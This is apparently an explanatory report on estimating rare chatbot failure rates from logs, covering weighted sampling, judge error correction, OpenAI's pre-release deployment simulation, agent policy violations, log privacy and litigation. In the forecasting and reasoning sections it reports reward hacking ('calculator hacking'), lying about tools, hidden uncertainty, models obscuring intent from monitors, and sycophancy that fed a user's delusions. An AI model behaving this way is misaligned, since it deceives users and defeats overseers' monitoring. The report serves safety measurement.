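With 1,000 labels and a rate of 5%, the margin of error is 1.4 percentage points, which is good enough for most purposes. Measuring rare failures takes far more labels. At a rate of 0.1%, even 10,000 labels only narrow the estimate to between roughly 0.04% and 0.16%, because the sample contains only about ten bad answers. To measure that rate to within a tenth of its value, the kitchenware shop would have to label about 384,000 answers.

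### Weighted sampling

Pinterest reduces the number of labels it needs by drawing risky posts more often and then correcting for having done so. The system measures prevalence as the share of views that went to posts breaking a given policy, so a post with 1,000 views counts 1,000 times as much as a post with one. Every day it works as follows:

1. Pinterest's existing safety models give each post a risk score.
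2. The system draws a sample in which a post's chance of selection is proportional to its views multiplied by its risk score.
3. A language model that can also read images labels each drawn post according to a written policy.
4. The system weights each label by the inverse of the post's draw probability and calculates the prevalence.

For the last step, it divides each drawn post's views by its draw probability. It adds up the results for the bad posts and divides by the total for all drawn posts. In symbols:

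estimated prevalence = Σ(*C*ᵢ*Y*ᵢ / *p*ᵢ) / Σ(*C*ᵢ / *p*ᵢ)

Here *C* is the number of views, *Y* is 1 for a bad post and 0 for a good one, and *p* is the probability of drawing the post. The sums run over all draws, so a post drawn twice counts twice.

Suppose the shop's assistant has posted only four public replies, and the shop makes ten draws:

| Reply | Views | Risk score | Draw probability | Bad? | Views ÷ probability | Times drawn |
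|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0.8 | 0.4 | Yes | 250 | 4 |
| B | 400 | 0.1 | 0.2 | No | 2,000 | 2 |
| C | 300 | 0.2 | 0.3 | No | 1,000 | 3 |
| D | 200 | 0.1 | 0.1 | No | 2,000 | 1 |

Four of the ten draws are bad, but 40% is far too high an estimate of the failure rate because the shop deliberately drew reply A more often. The weights of the bad draws add up to 4 × 250 = 1,000, and the weights of all ten draws add up to 10,000, so the weighted estimate is 10%. This matches the true rate, 100 bad views out of 1,000, only because the draws happened to match their probabilities. If A had come up five times and B once, the estimate would have been 15%. A real sample has thousands of draws, so chance affects the estimate less.

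A poor risk score makes the estimate less precise but doesn't push it up or down. When Dobi and colleagues made the scores much worse in a simulation, the average estimate stayed within 0.3% of the true value, but the confidence interval became 63% wider. In production, samples drawn using the scores contained 6 to 11 times as many violating posts as samples drawn by views alone.

Sampling can rely too heavily on the scores. In the simulation, raising them to the fourth power made the interval 2.9 times as wide as with the plain scores, because the system rarely drew low-scoring posts and the few it did draw had very large weights.

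Pinterest also adds a small constant to every score so that each post has some chance of selection. Without it, if the shop's detector scored answers about copper pans on induction hobs at zero, they would always be left out of the sample, and weighting can't correct for answers that had no chance of being selected.

Most of the method also works on chatbot logs. Because most chatbot answers have one reader, the probability of drawing an answer usually depends only on its risk score, and the formula estimates the share of answers that are bad. Pinterest already has risk scores, but the shop would have to run a detector on its whole log to get them. The shop's labelling model would also need the conversation and the retrieved documents.

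One labeled sample can provide estimates for several groups. Pinterest stores how many of each post's views came from each country and each part of the site, then uses the same labels to calculate separate rates. The shop could do this for each model version, language or topic, though small groups will have wide margins of error.

### When the labels are wrong

Weighting corrects for how the system drew the sample, but the labels may still be wrong. If the labeller has recall *r* and false positive rate *f*, the measured rate is:

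measured = *r* × true + *f* × (1 − true)

If 1,000 of a million answers are bad, the true rate is 0.1%. A labeller with 90% recall and a false positive rate of only 0.1% marks 900 of the bad answers and 999 of the good ones. The measured rate is 1,899 in a million, or 0.19%, almost twice the true rate.

False positives can also make an improvement look smaller than it is. If the shop halves the true rate to 0.05%, the measured rate falls by only 24%, from 0.19% to 0.145%. False positives and missed failures cancel out at a true rate of about 1%. Above that, the labeller underestimates the rate, and at a true rate of 5% it would report 4.6%.

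A small error in a rate can amount to many conversations when the rate is scaled up. Sharma and colleagues calculated that if a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 of them would have severe potential to distort beliefs. At that scale, a detector with a false positive rate of 0.05% would wrongly flag about 50,000 conversations a day.

**The Rogan-Gladen correction** comes from epidemiology, where researchers use it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Rearranging the formula for the measured rate gives:

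true = (measured − *f*) / (*r* − *f*)

In the example, this is (0.1899% − 0.1%) / (90% − 0.1%) = 0.1%, the true rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies the correction to judge models and adds a confidence interval that allows for uncertainty about *r* and *f*.

The shop has to estimate both numbers from answers that people have labelled, and a small mistake in *f* matters a great deal. The table shows the corrected rate for different estimates when the measured rate is 0.1899%:

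| Estimated *f* | Estimated *r* | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10% (correct) | 90% (correct) | 0.100% |
| 0.05% | 90% | 0.156% |
| 0.15% | 90% | 0.044% |
| 0.20% | 90% | −0.011% |
| 0.10% | 80% | 0.113% |

Underestimating recall by ten percentage points changes the estimated failure rate by about an eighth, but overestimating *f* by 0.1 percentage points makes the estimate negative.

Measuring *f* accurately requires checking many good answers. If people check 10,000 good answers and find that the labeller wrongly marked ten, the true *f* could be anywhere from about 0.05% to 0.18%. The corrected rate could then be anywhere from 0.007% to 0.16%, before allowing for chance in the main sample.

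Pinterest normally publishes the uncorrected rate but applies the correction once *f* reaches about a tenth of the measured rate. To estimate *r* and *f*, people check some posts from the daily sample, since a separately chosen test set might contain easier posts. Dobi and colleagues treat a sudden rise in a rare violation as suspect, so the system labels the same posts again and experts check the ones that affect the estimate most.

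The correction fails if the labeller marks good and bad answers equally often, because *r* − *f* is then zero, as *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* explains. A difference close to zero is also a problem. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) measured the equivalent of *r* − *f* for the judge Mistral Large on biology questions. It was 0.38 for answers by Qwen 2.5 but only 0.09 for answers by Gemma 3, so the judge was barely better than guessing on Gemma's answers.

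The shop should measure *r* and *f* again when it changes its assistant, even if the judge stays the same, because a judge's error rates can differ from one model to another. On the biology questions, measuring the error rates once and using them for every model produced a confident estimate that the less accurate model was the better one.

Fiedler found that another method, PPI++, worked better with weak judges. It starts from the rate that people found in a small sample and adjusts it by the difference between the judge's rates on the large and small samples. Suppose people find that 3% of 2,000 answers are bad, and the judge flags 5% of those answers and 6% of the whole log. The simplest version of the method gives 3% + (6% − 5%) = 4%. PPI++ multiplies the adjustment by a factor chosen to make the estimate as precise as possible. But if the true rate were 0.1%, the 2,000 answers would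 contain only about two failures, so the starting rate would be unreliable.

### Finding no failures

If a failure has a true rate *p*, the chance of finding none in *n* random answers is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. Finding no failures in 100,000 answers is therefore compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate as high as about 3 in 100,000. At that rate, a service that gives 50,000 answers a day would have about 1.5 failures a day, or about 550 a year.

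Medical researchers use the same rule when no patient in a trial suffers a side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises them to consider how thoroughly the trial checked for side effects, as well as how many patients took part. For a log, this means dividing the bound by the labeller's recall. If the labeller catches half of the failures, finding none in 100,000 answers is compatible with a failure rate as high as 6 in 100,000.

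Ruling out a rate above one in a million would take three million labelled answers, even with perfect labels. For a single prompt, researchers can use a version of weighted sampling instead. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) deals with prompts that produce a harmful answer at most once in 10,000 attempts. The researchers draw answers from a less safe model, which produces harmful ones more often. They weight each answer by how likely the original model was to write it, relative to the less safe model. This estimates the risk for one prompt, but the company still needs its log to learn how often users send such prompts.

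### Forecasting rates with old conversations

A company can also use its logs to estimate how often a new model will fail before any customer has used it. OpenAI calls its method Deployment Simulation. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe these steps:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, and cut each one off after a message from the user.
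2. Have the new model write the next answer.
3. Search the new answers automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has described yet.
4. Have a judge model count the known kinds. The share of answers with each kind is the forecast.
5. After the release, run the same judge on real conversations and compare the results.

OpenAI used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 and tracked 20 categories, with GPT-5 Thinking as the judge. The conversations came from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and the sample excluded business accounts and conversations with attached files. Strictly, the forecasts apply only to traffic that meets these conditions.

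OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives the median error as 1.5-fold. If the real rate was 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be 15 or 6.7. The worst errors could be roughly ten times larger. OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. At that rate, the behaviour would occur about once in the whole sample for three of the four models in the study.

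These are some of the results for GPT-5.4 Thinking, per 100,000 answers:

| Category | Previous model's real rate | Forecast | Real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

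The simulation correctly predicted that lying about tools would become three times as common. But for fabricated facts and calculator hacking, OpenAI would have done better to assume no change. Across all 20 categories, the simulation was no more accurate than that assumption. It did beat the assumption in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, which are the cases where a developer most needs a forecast.

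Williams and colleagues also compared the simulation with OpenAI's sets of difficult prompts in 13 cases where the rate of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 cases, and the difficult prompts did so in 7.

 

OpenAI registered its first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before releasing GPT-5.4 Thinking. It then made the simulation more realistic and revised the forecasts in April, after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the real rates.

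Most of the large errors arose because the simulation did not reproduce ChatGPT's working conditions closely enough. Williams and colleagues established this by having GPT-5.4 answer its users' messages a second time and comparing the new answers with the original ones. If the simulation had reproduced those conditions perfectly, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

**Calculator hacking** is GPT-5.1's habit of using its search tool as a calculator. It is a form of reward hacking, in which a model learns behaviour that scores well in training without doing what the developer wanted. It was the only significant new misbehaviour OpenAI knew of in the ChatGPT conversations it studied. When OpenAI later simulated GPT-5.1's release, the automatic search found the habit, so the method would have revealed it before release. Williams and colleagues call this limited evidence because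 it is one fairly common behaviour.

The search of about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations found no new behaviours. The rule for zero findings would give an upper bound of 0.4 in 100,000, but the researchers claim a weaker bound of 2.9 in 100,000. They assumed that the search would detect a new behaviour only if it occurred at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new behaviours. Under these assumptions, the search is almost certain to find a behaviour only if it occurs on average about 20 times in 700,000 conversations.

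OpenAI reports that calculator hacking did not appear in the later simulation of GPT-5.6 Sol. That is encouraging, but the simulation of GPT-5.4 had underestimated the frequency of this behavior 21-fold. OpenAI has since changed the simulation so much that it could not fairly check its forecasts for GPT-5.5.

Agents are harder to simulate because their tools can change files or send messages. OpenAI therefore has another model simulate the tools' replies, giving it the original conversation, a copy of the code and records of earlier replies. In a test on coding tasks, a judge saw a real run and a simulated one and had to pick the real one. It chose the simulated run 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the simulator was not given this information, the judge chose the simulated run 11.6% of the time.

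### Forecasts from public conversations

Outsiders without access to OpenAI's private logs can replay WildChat, a public collection of volunteers' conversations. When Williams and colleagues did this with three models, the estimated rates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. The WildChat estimates correctly predicted which of two models would have the lower rate in 63.9% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%.

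Judges normally see the model's reasoning trace when they look for deception, but outsiders rarely have access to it. OpenAI therefore repeated the test without the traces. Its publications give different figures:

| Source | Models | Categories | Error with traces | Error without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Williams and colleagues | 3 | All | 2.44-fold | Not given |
| Williams and colleagues | 3 | Misalignment only | 2.5-fold | 3.1-fold |
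| Sheahan and Carroll | 5 | Misalignment only | 3.6-fold | 4.0-fold |

OpenAI's main announcement uses the 2.44 figure, while the companion post by Sheahan and Carroll uses the 3.6 figure. The misalignment categories cover behaviour such as lying about tools, but not disallowed content. Sheahan and Carroll attribute the differences from the paper to the additional models they tested.

Both comparisons suggest that the estimates are only modestly worse on average without the traces, and in the three-model test the difference was not statistically significant. But without them, the error roughly tripled for concealed uncertainty, where a model presents a doubtful answer as certain.

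WildChat's short conversations may explain why its errors were about 37 times larger in the agentic categories. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting, so the models had few chances to mishandle a long task. The figure of 37 must come from a different calculation than the average of 3.6 across all eight misalignment categories. Six of the eight are agentic, so errors that large would have made the average much higher.

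Calculator hacking was an exception. GPT-5.1 produced it on WildChat prompts at about the same rate as in real use, even though the original conversations predate the behavior. A public log can therefore be used to find a new model's faults, if its prompts can elicit them.

### Users in distress

In October 2025 OpenAI published estimates of how often ChatGPT users show signs of a mental health crisis. They measure what users write, not how often ChatGPT fails, but they involve the same difficulties as any rare event. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives these figures:

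| Signs | Users active in a week | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Possible suicidal planning, thoughts or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |

The share of users is higher than the share of messages because a user who sends many messages is counted if just one of them qualifies. The two suicide figures also use different definitions. The figure for users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the figure for messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts.

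OpenAI calls these its best current estimates and warns that they may change significantly as its definitions, methods and users change. Because the events are rare, small differences in measurement can shift the estimates substantially. Some users show more than one kind of sign, so adding the categories would count those users more than once.

OpenAI says it has to accept some false positives to find a useful share of the cases, and compares the problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, the same rate it gives for messages with signs of psychosis or mania. At that prevalence, the labeller with 90% recall and a 0.1% false positive rate would flag 0.109% of messages, about 11 times the true rate. To keep the overstatement below 10%, its false positive rate could be no more than about 2 in 100,000. OpenAI did not publish its detector's error rates or say whether it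 had corrected for them.

Experts also disagree about what counts as a good reply to such messages. Clinicians who rated ChatGPT's responses agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time. Their disagreement adds uncertainty to any estimate of how often ChatGPT handles these conversations badly.

If ChatGPT mishandled a tenth of the messages with signs of psychosis or mania, the failures would make up one in 100,000 of all messages, and a random sample of 100,000 messages would have a 37% chance of containing none. Because such failures are so rare, OpenAI also tests its models on sets of more than 1,000 difficult conversations.

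## What logs leave out

Measuring a failure rate from logs means recognising the failures in them. Nobody can do that if the log lacks the fact that made an answer wrong, and some conversations are never logged. Better logging would close some of these gaps, but it would often reduce users' privacy.

### Facts outside the conversation

Suppose somebody asks an AI agent to share a company's onboarding folder with a new engineer. The folder contains a handbook, a set-up guide and a "Team Reference Sheet", and the agent shares all three. But the sheet contains guidance on pay that only HR staff and managers may read, and HR had put it in the folder only temporarily. A judge model that checks the log against the company's policy will find no violation, because the log shows only a polite request and an agent that carried it out.

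Wu and Gong (2026) use this example in *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* to introduce actions that look normal and were requested by the user, but break a rule because of facts the agent can't see. The deciding fact can be who receives the data, as with the engineer. It can also be something the agent did earlier in the session, such as reading a confidential financial report before writing a summary for an outside partner. Or it can be that something has expired, such as the contract of a lawyer to whom the agent sends a file.

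To measure the problem, Wu and Gong built PhantomPolicy, a set of 60 cases that should end in a violation if the agent simply complies and 60 similar cases that should not. The cases take place in a fictional company with 30 contacts and 40 documents. Three of the contacts are named John Chen: an outside lawyer, a former outside lawyer and a manager at the company. The agent's tools return ordinary business data without warning labels.

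Five models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke a rule in 54 to 59 of the 60 risky cases, and in 2 to 8 of the safe ones. They had been instructed to be proactive and not to ask unnecessary questions, which probably raised the rates. When Wu and Gong added the company's general rules to the instructions, the violation rate in risky cases fell from 95% to 41%, though the agents still couldn't see which people and documents the rules applied to.

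People reviewed all 600 recorded runs from the first test and found 304 violations. Wu and Gong then ran two automatic checkers on the same runs:

| Checker | What it had | Violations caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern check | The visible text and files | 122 (40%) | 5 |
| Sentinel | A full model of the company's people, documents and rules | 267 (88%) | 5 |

The pattern check only looks for things like sums of money and the word "salary", so a good judge model might catch more. But the judge model still wouldn't have the facts needed to decide, because the researchers deliberately kept them out of the text.

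Sentinel stores people and documents as a network, labelled with facts such as who may read a document and whether a contact is still active. For each action, it makes a temporary copy of the network, adds the action's effects and tests the copy against seven rules. For the financial report, it records that the agent has read an internal document, adds a link from that document to the outside partner, and blocks the email because internal data would reach an outsider. Sentinel produces the same result for a recorded action as for a live one, so a company could use it to search a log.

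Its overall accuracy was 93.0%, under favourable conditions. The same researchers wrote the cases and the rules, and they gave Sentinel every fact it needed. In a further experiment, they removed people, documents and other items from its model at random:

| Share of items left in the model | Average share of violations caught |
|---|---|
| 100% | 100% |
| 90% | 87% |
| 70% | 69% |
| 50% | 52% |
| 0% | 20% |

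Sentinel scored 88% against the human reviewers' labels, but this experiment starts at 100% by construction. Some facts matter much more than others. Without the labels that separate internal from external people and documents, Sentinel caught only 40%.

Better logging could supply most of the missing facts needed to judge whether an agent broke a policy. Companies usually have these facts in a staff directory or a document system, but those records change. If HR relabels a document in April, an investigator in May needs to know which label it had when the agent shared it. The log should therefore record the recipient's status and each document's access label at the time of the action. It would still miss facts that nobody wrote down, such as a manager's spoken promise to keep a supplier's prices secret.

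### What the user did with the answer

The kettle record ends with the assistant promising a returns period of 24 months. The customer may rely on that and try to return the kettle in month 20, or may read the returns page that evening and forget the chatbot. The log is the same in both cases. OpenAI only learned that a spreadsheet macro had deleted a user's data because the user came back and complained.

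A business can find out more by linking each conversation to its other records. Suppose the kitchenware shop gave 400 customers the wrong period, and 30 of them (7.5%) tried to return a kettle after the twelfth month. If 2% of customers who received the correct period also tried, about 8 of the 30 would probably have tried anyway, so the wrong answer probably accounts for about 22 attempts.

This works only for consequences that show up in the shop's own records. If the assistant recommends a dangerous mixture of cleaning products, any injury will appear in a hospital's records, not the shop's. The maker of a general chatbot learns even less, because its users act on the answers in their own homes and in other companies' systems. It can survey them, but the people who reply may differ from those who don't. Linking records is also intrusive, because it adds what people did next to the record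 of what they asked.

### Missing or misleading reasoning

The reasoning trace in the kettle record includes a reason for applying the longer returns period, which is that the kettle is faulty. Nothing in the trace shows why the model wrote 24 months when the returns page listed 12. Part of a model's answer can be determined without any written reasoning, and a trace can include a sensible reason that had no effect on the answer.

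Storing every trace would therefore solve only half of the problem. Some businesses can't store full traces, because their provider returns only a summary or nothing. OpenAI's test without traces showed that their absence matters most when a model's answer hides something, such as the model's uncertainty. OpenAI warns in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* that future models may reason less legibly, leave out key steps or learn to obscure their intent, which could cause detectors that depend on the trace to fail.

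An investigator can test an explanation by rerunning the model. The shop could send the stored input to the same model several times with the returns page and several times without. If the answer is 24 months either way, the page probably had little influence, even if the trace suggests otherwise.

### Conversations that nobody can analyse

Providers delete many conversations or never store them. According to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025), the company normally erases a ChatGPT conversation from its systems within 30 days after the user deletes it. After 30 days, it also removes from its logs the inputs and outputs of its API, which developers use to access its models.

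Some businesses have zero data retention contracts. Under these, the provider processes data in real time and discards it immediately, according to *OpenAI Wants Enterprises to Trust Its Frontier Models With Sensitive Customer Data* (Willing, 2026). The business can still keep its own log, so the missing logs affect the model's developer more than the business. When someone runs a downloaded model on their own computer, the developer receives no data.

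Other conversations exist but are off limits. OpenAI's forecasts of failure rates, for instance, covered only users who let it use their data. If people who refuse also use the chatbot differently, perhaps because they discuss their health or their employer's secrets, a rate based only on the others will be wrong. Here is an invented example:

| Users | Share of conversations | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
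| Allow analysis | 60% | 1% |
| Refuse | 40% | 3% |
| All | 100% | 1.8% |

The company would measure 1%, and a larger sample would only make it more confident in that figure. Without any information about the users who refuse analysis, it can conclude only that the overall rate lies between 0.6% and 40.6%. The measured rate can instead be too high, if the people who allow analysis are the ones who like to test a chatbot's limits.

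Deletion can bias a log even if everybody consents. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 conversations contain a failure, and users delete 30% of those but only 5% of the rest. The log then holds 700 failures among 94,750 conversations, and the measured rate falls from 1% to 0.74%.

If a company still knows the language, length and model version of the missing conversations, it can reduce the bias by giving more weight to similar conversations in the log. This corrects only for differences the company has recorded. Better logging won't help where the user or the customer has refused to be logged, and overriding the refusal would break a promise.

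### Contractors who read real chats

People have to read some conversations to measure a detector's mistakes and to recognise unfamiliar kinds of failure. But users tell chatbots things they would not tell a stranger.

Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, reported for the news site 404 Media that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT prompts, sometimes with the whole conversation, and to rate the replies. One aim was to make ChatGPT less sycophantic, a fault that automatic tests missed in 2025. The contractors do not see usernames. OpenAI told Cox that it tries to remove personal information first, but that sensitive details can still get through. One person who works with the prompts doubted that users imagine a contractor reading them.

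Constantin (2026) reports in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* that reviewers can see a summary of the user's "memories", which sometimes shows what the person has used ChatGPT for and where they may live. OpenAI removes personal information with a model called Privacy Filter, but says the filter can miss uncommon identifiers and remove too little when it has little context.

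404 Media asked OpenAI where it tells users that people may read their chats. OpenAI replied after publication, pointing to a help page. Constantin argues that under a 2025 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice, which did not concern OpenAI, a company must inform people when it collects their data, even if whoever later reads the data could not identify them. Anthropic also uses human reviewers, but only for users who opt in.

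### The preservation order against OpenAI

A court can force a company to keep conversations that users wanted to erase. The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI over its use of their articles. On 13 May 2025 a magistrate judge, Ona Wang, ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be ...", according to a court filing by the publishers (News Plaintiffs, 2026). The order covered most consumer accounts, including chats users had deleted, but not ChatGPT Enterprise or businesses with zero data retention.

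According to the court's order of 16 May, *In re Open AI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig* (2025), OpenAI argued that the relatively few conversations it had destroyed could add little to the tens of billions it already held. That is true only if the deleted conversations resemble the others, and someone who used ChatGPT to get around a newspaper's paywall might be more likely than most people to delete the evidence. OpenAI also had a strong privacy objection to keeping deleted chats, because it had promised users that those chats would disappear. Its duty to keep new data indefinitely ended on 26 September 2025, though in October it was still storing a limited set from April to September.

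By then the dispute had moved to how many old chats the publishers could see. They had asked for 120 million, and the two sides settled on a random sample of 20 million from December 2022 to November 2024. OpenAI then resisted handing over the whole sample, telling the court that more than 99.99% of the chats had nothing to do with the publishers' claims (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times' invasion of user privacy* (2025) describes the company's offer to search the sample instead for chats that might contain text from Times articles.

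A targeted search would have exposed far fewer private conversations. But a search for copied text can miss close paraphrases, and the publishers would have had to trust OpenAI's search. eWeek's *OpenAI Ordered to Hand Over 20M ChatGPT Logs* reports that Wang ruled that the chats were relevant and that several safeguards protected users' privacy. A district judge upheld the order in January 2026.

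The sample OpenAI had handed over in December contained more than 19 billion redactions made by an AI tool. Wang said this was over a thousand per conversation and called the data "unusable". OpenAI supplied a version with fewer redactions on 22 January. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that in March Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs from before it introduced a filter against reproducing protected text.

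In July 2026 the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI. They allege that it destroyed billions of conversations and kept deleting them after the order. They also allege that it replaced over a million chats in the sample because the originals had been deleted, and another 731,402 because of a processing error, which left too few chats in which ChatGPT had fetched web pages. If so, the sample is biased in the same way as a log from which users have deleted their failed chats.

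OpenAI's spokesperson called the allegations "blatantly false" (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026, *News outlets urge judge to sanction OpenAI in high-stakes AI copyright fight*). In August the company accused the publishers of trying to "rewrite history" (MLex, 2026, *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’*). In early November the publishers were still waiting for a ruling on summary judgment, which can decide claims without a trial (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

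Ryan Kriger, a university lecturer quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert*, argues that a company that really cared about privacy would collect less data and keep it no longer than it needed to. Keeping less would protect users from courts, hackers and curious staff, but it would also leave fewer conversations to search for failures.

### What privacy measures hide

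**De-identification** removes names, addresses and other details that could identify somebody, but reviewers often need those details. If a filter removes the delivery date from the kettle record, reviewers can't tell whether the customer is still within the returns period. If it removes the recipient of an email, they can't tell whether the agent sent a confidential file to the wrong John Chen.

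Replacing details consistently preserves more information than blanking them out. The shop could replace each customer's name with a code and shift all dates in a conversation by the same number of days. A reviewer could still work out how long ago the kettle arrived, but could no longer check whether a price was correct on the day of the answer.

**Aggregate reporting** publishes totals and rates without the conversations behind them. It protects individuals well if the groups are large, so companies often leave small groups out. Three dangerous answers about the same kettle would not appear in a report that omits every group with fewer than ten cases. Readers also can't see what the company counted as a failure in practice.

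In August 2026 OpenAI previewed **Private Safety Processing**, which automatically looks for abuse spread over several sessions without letting OpenAI staff see customers' prompts or the responses. Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative* (2026) contrasts this with Anthropic's policy of keeping data for 30 days. OpenAI also plans to encrypt ChatGPT messages so that it can't read them, except in serious cases that its software may pass to a small team.

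These systems could cover customers who would never agree to human review, which would reduce the selection bias. But if staff can't read the conversations, they can't count the false alarms among the flagged ones or find what the software missed in the rest. The company would have to test the detector on conversations from people who consent to review, and hope that it works equally well on everyone else's.

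### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or decide who can get a loan, to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help people identify risks and monitor the system after its release. The shop's assistant would not normally count as high-risk.

The Act sets minimum log contents only for certain systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. These systems must record when each use began and ended, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result.

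Articles 19 and 26 require the provider and the business that uses the system to keep the logs they control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless another law, particularly on data protection, provides otherwise. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as in hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law.

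A log could meet these requirements and still contain too little information to reveal a hallucination. For example, the log of a system that summarises job applications for a recruiter might contain the time, the applicant's number, the model version, a score and the name of the recruiter who opened the summary. An inspector could use it to reconstruct who used the system and when, and to notice if scores suddenly drop.

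Suppose the summary said that an applicant had no management experience, although her CV said she had managed a team of eight. The log holds neither the summary nor the CV, so a reviewer can't find the error there. If the employer deletes its logs after six months and she complains in the eighth, the score is gone too. Storing the summary and the exact version of the CV would let the reviewer find the error, but the employer would then hold more personal data about people it never hired and would need a legal basis for keeping it.

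### Why outsiders can seldom check the figures

To check a company's published failure rate, an outsider would need the conversations, the definition of a failure and the detector's error rates. Companies publish definitions and sometimes error rates, but they keep the conversations private. OpenAI acknowledges that developers have better access to representative conversations than outside auditors, and suggests that better public datasets could narrow the difference. For now, replaying public conversations from WildChat gives a rough estimate of how a model behaves, but it can't show whether a company counted its own failures correctly.

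Even a court order gives limited access to logs. The publishers first asked for ChatGPT's output logs in May and June 2024 and received a usable sample in January 2026. According to OpenAI, only the publishers' outside lawyers and technical consultants would be able to see the chats, and they could not make them public. Other researchers therefore can't repeat the analysis.

An independent auditor working inside the company could draw the sample, have people label it and publish only the rate, so that no conversation leaves the company. The auditor would also have to confirm that the log is complete, for instance by comparing it with billing records. If the company charged customers for 1.5 million answers in June and the log contains 1.2 million, a fifth of the answers are missing, and the auditor should find out why before calculating any rate.

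## Delay between a harmful answer and a response to it

Even with a complete log and an accurate detector, a company finds a harmful answer only after the user has received it. The timeline below tracks the kettle answer, which promised a 24-month returns period and an immediate refund. The times are invented.

| Step | Time | What sets the wait before it |
|---|---|---|
| Answer: the customer reads it | Saturday, 10:42 | |
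| Log: the software stores the record | Saturday, 10:43 | How often the software sends records to storage |
| Scan: the detectors start work | Sunday, 02:00 | The schedule, here once a night |
| Flag: a judge model marks the answer | Sunday, 02:40 | Computing power and the amount of text |
| Human reading | Monday, 11:00 | Working hours and the number of flags ahead in the queue |
| Decision | Monday, 15:00 | Whether the reviewer may decide alone |
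| Action: the shop emails the customer | Tuesday, 09:00 | Who has to write and approve the message |

The process takes about 70 hours, but the software runs for less than one of them. If the software scanned the shop's log every hour, it would flag the answer before noon on Saturday. The customer would still hear nothing until Tuesday, because nobody reads flags at the weekend.

A backlog of unread flags can add days to the delay. If 120 flags arrive each day and staff read 100, the queue grows by 20 a day. After 30 days, 600 flags are waiting, and a new one would wait six days if staff read them in order of arrival. Ranking flags by urgency gets the urgent ones read sooner, but the others then wait longer.

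How much a delay matters depends on when the harm occurs. The kettle arrived in February 2026, so the wrong returns period can't harm the customer until the correct one ends in February 2027. The refund promise is more urgent, because the customer may rely on it and buy a new kettle that afternoon. If the assistant recommends a dangerous mixture of cleaning products, the customer may be in hospital before the first scan of the logs.

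Other harms build up over weeks, so a nightly scan is fast enough to prevent most of the damage if somebody acts on the results.

### The Allan Brooks transcripts

In May 2025 ChatGPT convinced Allan Brooks, a Canadian small-business owner, that he had made a great mathematical discovery and that the world's fate depended on him. *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Brooks had no history of mental illness. He spent 300 hours in the conversation and stopped believing the claims after about three weeks, with help from Google's chatbot, Gemini. A nightly scan of the logs would have run about 20 times in those three weeks.

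Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, analysed the ChatGPT transcripts with Brooks's permission. They contain more than a million words, which would take a reviewer about 67 hours to read at 250 words a minute. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) reports that OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages.

The tools were classifiers that OpenAI had developed with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and released for anyone to use. Landymore reports in *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis* that they flagged more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages to Brooks as showing "unwavering agreement" and more than 90% as affirming his "uniqueness".

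These results come from a conversation that Adler chose in hindsight because it had ended badly. To know whether the classifiers would have singled Brooks out, OpenAI would also need their results for ordinary conversations. A conversation with 85% of its messages flagged would stand out if the classifiers flag 5% of ordinary messages, but if they flag 60%, reviewers would have had a huge number of similar conversations to read. The rate for ordinary messages may well have been high that spring, because ChatGPT was flattering a lot of people.

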